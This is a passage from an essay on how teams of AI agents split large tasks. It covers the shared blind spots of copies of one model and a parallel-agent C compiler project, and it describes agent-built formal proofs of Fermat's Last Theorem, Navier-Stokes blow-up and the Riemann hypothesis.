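Copies of one model may all fail at the same problems. Suppose a model cannot solve half of the problems in some field, because of a gap in its training, and each copy has a 40% chance of solving any of the others. One copy solves 20% of all the problems. Ten copies solve

0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰)

of them, or just under 50%, instead of the 89% they would solve if their chances were independent. A thousand copies cannot do better than 50%. An operator can make copies more varied by giving them different instructions, but this may not fill a gap that they all share.

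A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context*. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, while members of a team have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it. They call this a "coordination tax". The relay programmers faced a similar problem when they had to understand a stranger's notes in ten minutes.

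Copying also does not shorten a serial step. A model that works ten times as fast as a person can finish a chain of 100 steps in a tenth of the time, but a thousand copies of it would take as long as one. When a team of agents finishes something quickly, the reason may be the speed of each agent more than the number of agents.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested some of these arguments in early 2026. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a *compiler*, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The result could compile the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

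The agents had no manager and did not send one another messages. To claim a task, an agent put a text file in a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the software made the second choose another. One agent's changes often conflicted with another's, but the agents could usually resolve the conflict themselves.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each agent could work on a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which Carlini calls "one giant task". Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

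Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler that already handled the kernel correctly. Suppose the kernel had 1,000 files and the new compiler mistranslated 16 of them. Each agent would compile a random 50 files with the new compiler and the other 950 with GCC. If the kernel ran, those 50 files were fine. If it crashed, the fault was among the 50, and the agent could switch some of them to GCC to narrow it down. Because the agents tested different files, they found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Later, they also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

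The agents had instructions to break the problem into small pieces, but Carlini himself found a way to break up the kernel. He writes that most of his effort went into designing the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He was therefore the project's architect, even though he let the agents choose their tasks.

The repeated bug suggests that the task had no parallel pieces until Carlini created some. It is weaker evidence that copies share blind spots. The bug blocked all other work, so sixteen human programmers would probably have run into it too.

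The agents also spent a lot of time getting their bearings because each session started without any memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told them to keep detailed notes on the state of the project. They often wrote code for things the compiler could already do, so he gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. He asked another to criticise the overall design. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and he added automatic checks to block such changes.

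Some problems remained. The code for one part of starting Linux on an ordinary PC must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it used GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix such problems and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities, so extra copies of the same model might not have helped.

Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *The Claude C Compiler*, one of Lattner's conclusions was that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the writing of code. These are mostly the jobs of the architect and the integrator.

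### When a team does worse than one agent

Carlini did not run the same project with a single agent for comparison. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, using nine models from three companies. They tried four kinds of team. In one, agents worked separately and a program put their answers together without comparing them. In another, agents discussed the task with each other. A third had a coordinator who handed out the work and checked it, and a fourth combined a coordinator with some discussion. The table shows the average share of tasks completed by a single agent and by the first three kinds of team:

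| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Discussion | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Finding information online | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

Teams did much better than a single agent at financial analysis because their agents could look into different sources at the same time. The single agent searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, and made little progress with any of them.

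They did much worse at planning in Minecraft, where players combine materials to make objects. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in a grid and made the wall. A team with a coordinator gave the recipe to one agent, had another check which materials were available, though every agent could already see them, and left making the wall to a third. The team used much of its effort on messages about a three-step job.

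In the Minecraft experiments, every team had the same total number of steps as the single agent, so each member had fewer. This is a fair way to measure the effect of dividing work, but a company that starts more copies usually pays for more computing as well. If every agent had enough steps to do the whole task and a computer could recognise a correct answer, a team could keep its best attempt and do at least as well on average as one agent. The results therefore show that splitting a sequential task can waste effort, not that extra copies are harmful.

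The study also found that coordinators limited the damage from mistakes. One measure of mistakes, which estimates the extra computing work caused by poor coordination, grew 17.2-fold in teams of separate agents and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the share for single agents.

On tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tended to make results worse. A better model may therefore gain less from teamwork on the same task, though its operator could also give it harder tasks. The most advanced models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are far behind those of late 2026. The study's formula for predicting performance explained only a little over a third of the variation in results.

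### Keeping track of Fermat's Last Theorem

Agents have since worked together on much larger projects. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete proof in Lean, producing 13 million lines of code and about 29,500 theorems along the way.

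Several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Identical training and a lack of rivalry over credit were therefore not enough by themselves.

The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a lab at Columbia University, had built for people and AI agents to write formal proofs together. DAPLab (2026) describes a single tree of mathematical statements connected by their proofs, which agents used to see what the project still needed and choose what to prove next. They could also search plain-language descriptions of the theorems, which helped them reuse one another's results. Tao's blueprints had done much the same for human volunteers, but he had to write them himself, while the agents added new statements as they worked.

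Agents also did some of the integrators' work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that agents usually checked that a statement was true before others worked on it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's plan, and the second checked the objection and dropped the plan. On the fourth, an agent reviewing another's estimate that a lemma would take a few days noticed that the lemma depended on a theorem expected to take months.

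These examples show that one copy can catch another's mistakes, even though they have the same training. Finding a mistake in a proof may be easier than avoiding it, and a reviewer that has not spent hours on an idea can see it fresh. Copies could still share blind spots that none of them would notice.

During the run, people wrote none of the mathematics or code except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. But the founding idea and much of the architecture came from people, since the agents followed a published version of Wiles's proof and the opening came from a plan that mathematicians at Imperial College London had written. With these in place, the agents could use a shared record and mutual checking to do most of what a human integrator would have done.

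Anthropic's researchers also tried the platform on a smaller scale. Agents running on three ordinary personal subscriptions wrote a formal proof of Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used agents to solve a famous problem that had no published proof to follow. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that they do, if a smooth force acts on the fluid.

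The company started several groups of agents that could communicate only within their own group. Its researchers gave the groups different versions of the problem, so some looked for a proof that the motion always stays smooth and others looked for a case where it breaks down. This resembles Groves's decision to build several uranium plants at once. The researchers also told groups to explore different approaches, which suggests that they did not expect copies to do so without being told.

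Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids with no viscosity (internal friction), in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier-Stokes could be solved too. They moved agents to it from other famous problems and gave them the new solution to work from. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents had started, and another model then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

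The agents working on Navier-Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for roughly every 48,000 tokens, so they did most of their writing without talking to anyone. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs, far more than the number of messages, so the agents could not all have been consulting one another in the way that Brooks feared.

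People still made two of the most important decisions, which were to move agents after the easier problem was solved and to share ideas between groups. Oppenheimer had done something similar in 1944, when one measurement led him to reorganise his laboratory. An AI system might have made the same decisions. Codex combined the insights, but the researchers chose when to ask it to.

OpenAI did not report trying the problem with 100 or 1,000 agents of the same kind, so nobody can tell how much difference using 10,000 made. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A smaller group might have found the proof more slowly and cheaply, or not at all.

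The people involved competed for credit, even if the agents may not have. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours about work that turned out to be by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* that Buckmaster questioned whether the pair's private sessions with Codex had helped OpenAI. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If mathematicians worry about this, they may share less with AI systems, as people once kept ideas from one another.

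### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some simple exceptions. Knowing where these points are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

Claude had already tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis earlier in 2026. According to TechSpot, it tried 650 ideas that did not work and used 60 instances of itself to examine different approaches and check the results. It did not prove the hypothesis, but according to Anthropic it found a related result that raised the share of zeros known to be on the critical line above the previous record of 41.6%.

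On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the full hypothesis. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) includes a longer passage of the announcement, in which he says he had secretly planned to work on the problem since he was a student and had tried to learn every tool that might help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. Alpöge says he first saw, in a simpler setting, how two quite different ideas might combine, and then guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

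Alpöge gives one example from the later stage. The proof repeats a construction to stand in for a tool that exists in a simpler version of the problem but is hard to find for whole numbers. Claude suggested repeating it √X times for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means a thousand repetitions when X is a million. Alpöge says there were tens of moments like this.

By this account, Alpöge supplied at least part of the founding idea, and Claude worked out the details and also had many of the later ideas. The passage describes one person working with Claude, so it is evidence about what a human guide contributes, but only weak evidence about how to divide work among copies of an AI system.

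The 60 instances failed and the later attempt succeeded with Alpöge's guidance, but this comparison does not show how much he mattered, because the model may have improved and new mathematics had appeared in between. His timeline begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had announced and ends on 16 November. Other recent results needed much less guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

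### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, which ran to about 17 million lines. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Checking such a proof was easy to divide. Dozens of people compiled the code on their own computers, and several independent programs checked it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day. Kowalski had read every line as a referee for Polymath8, but no referee had to do that here.

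Alpöge had predicted that others would greatly simplify the proof, perhaps at once. Five days after his announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves exactly the same five theorems and passed all his checks.

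The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of how much work the proof required. If a manager had divided the original 17 million lines among 17,000 agents, a thousand lines each, the agents could have finished very quickly, but most of them would have been writing code the project didn't need. Carlini's agents similarly wasted effort by writing duplicate code. AI systems write so quickly that a project using them can tolerate much more of this waste than a human one, but someone who looks at all the pieces together can still save a lot of work. Sernau's group also had a finished proof to work from, so the rewriting could not have come first.

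Understanding the proof has been slower than checking it. Rubinstein wrote a guide for mathematicians with the help of three AI systems. The version of 22 November has 265 pages and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 statements in more familiar mathematical language, but does not fully prove any of them. Lean has already checked the whole proof, so the guide is not needed to show that the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians who want to use the proof's ideas on other problems still need a person or an AI system to explain how the pieces fit together.
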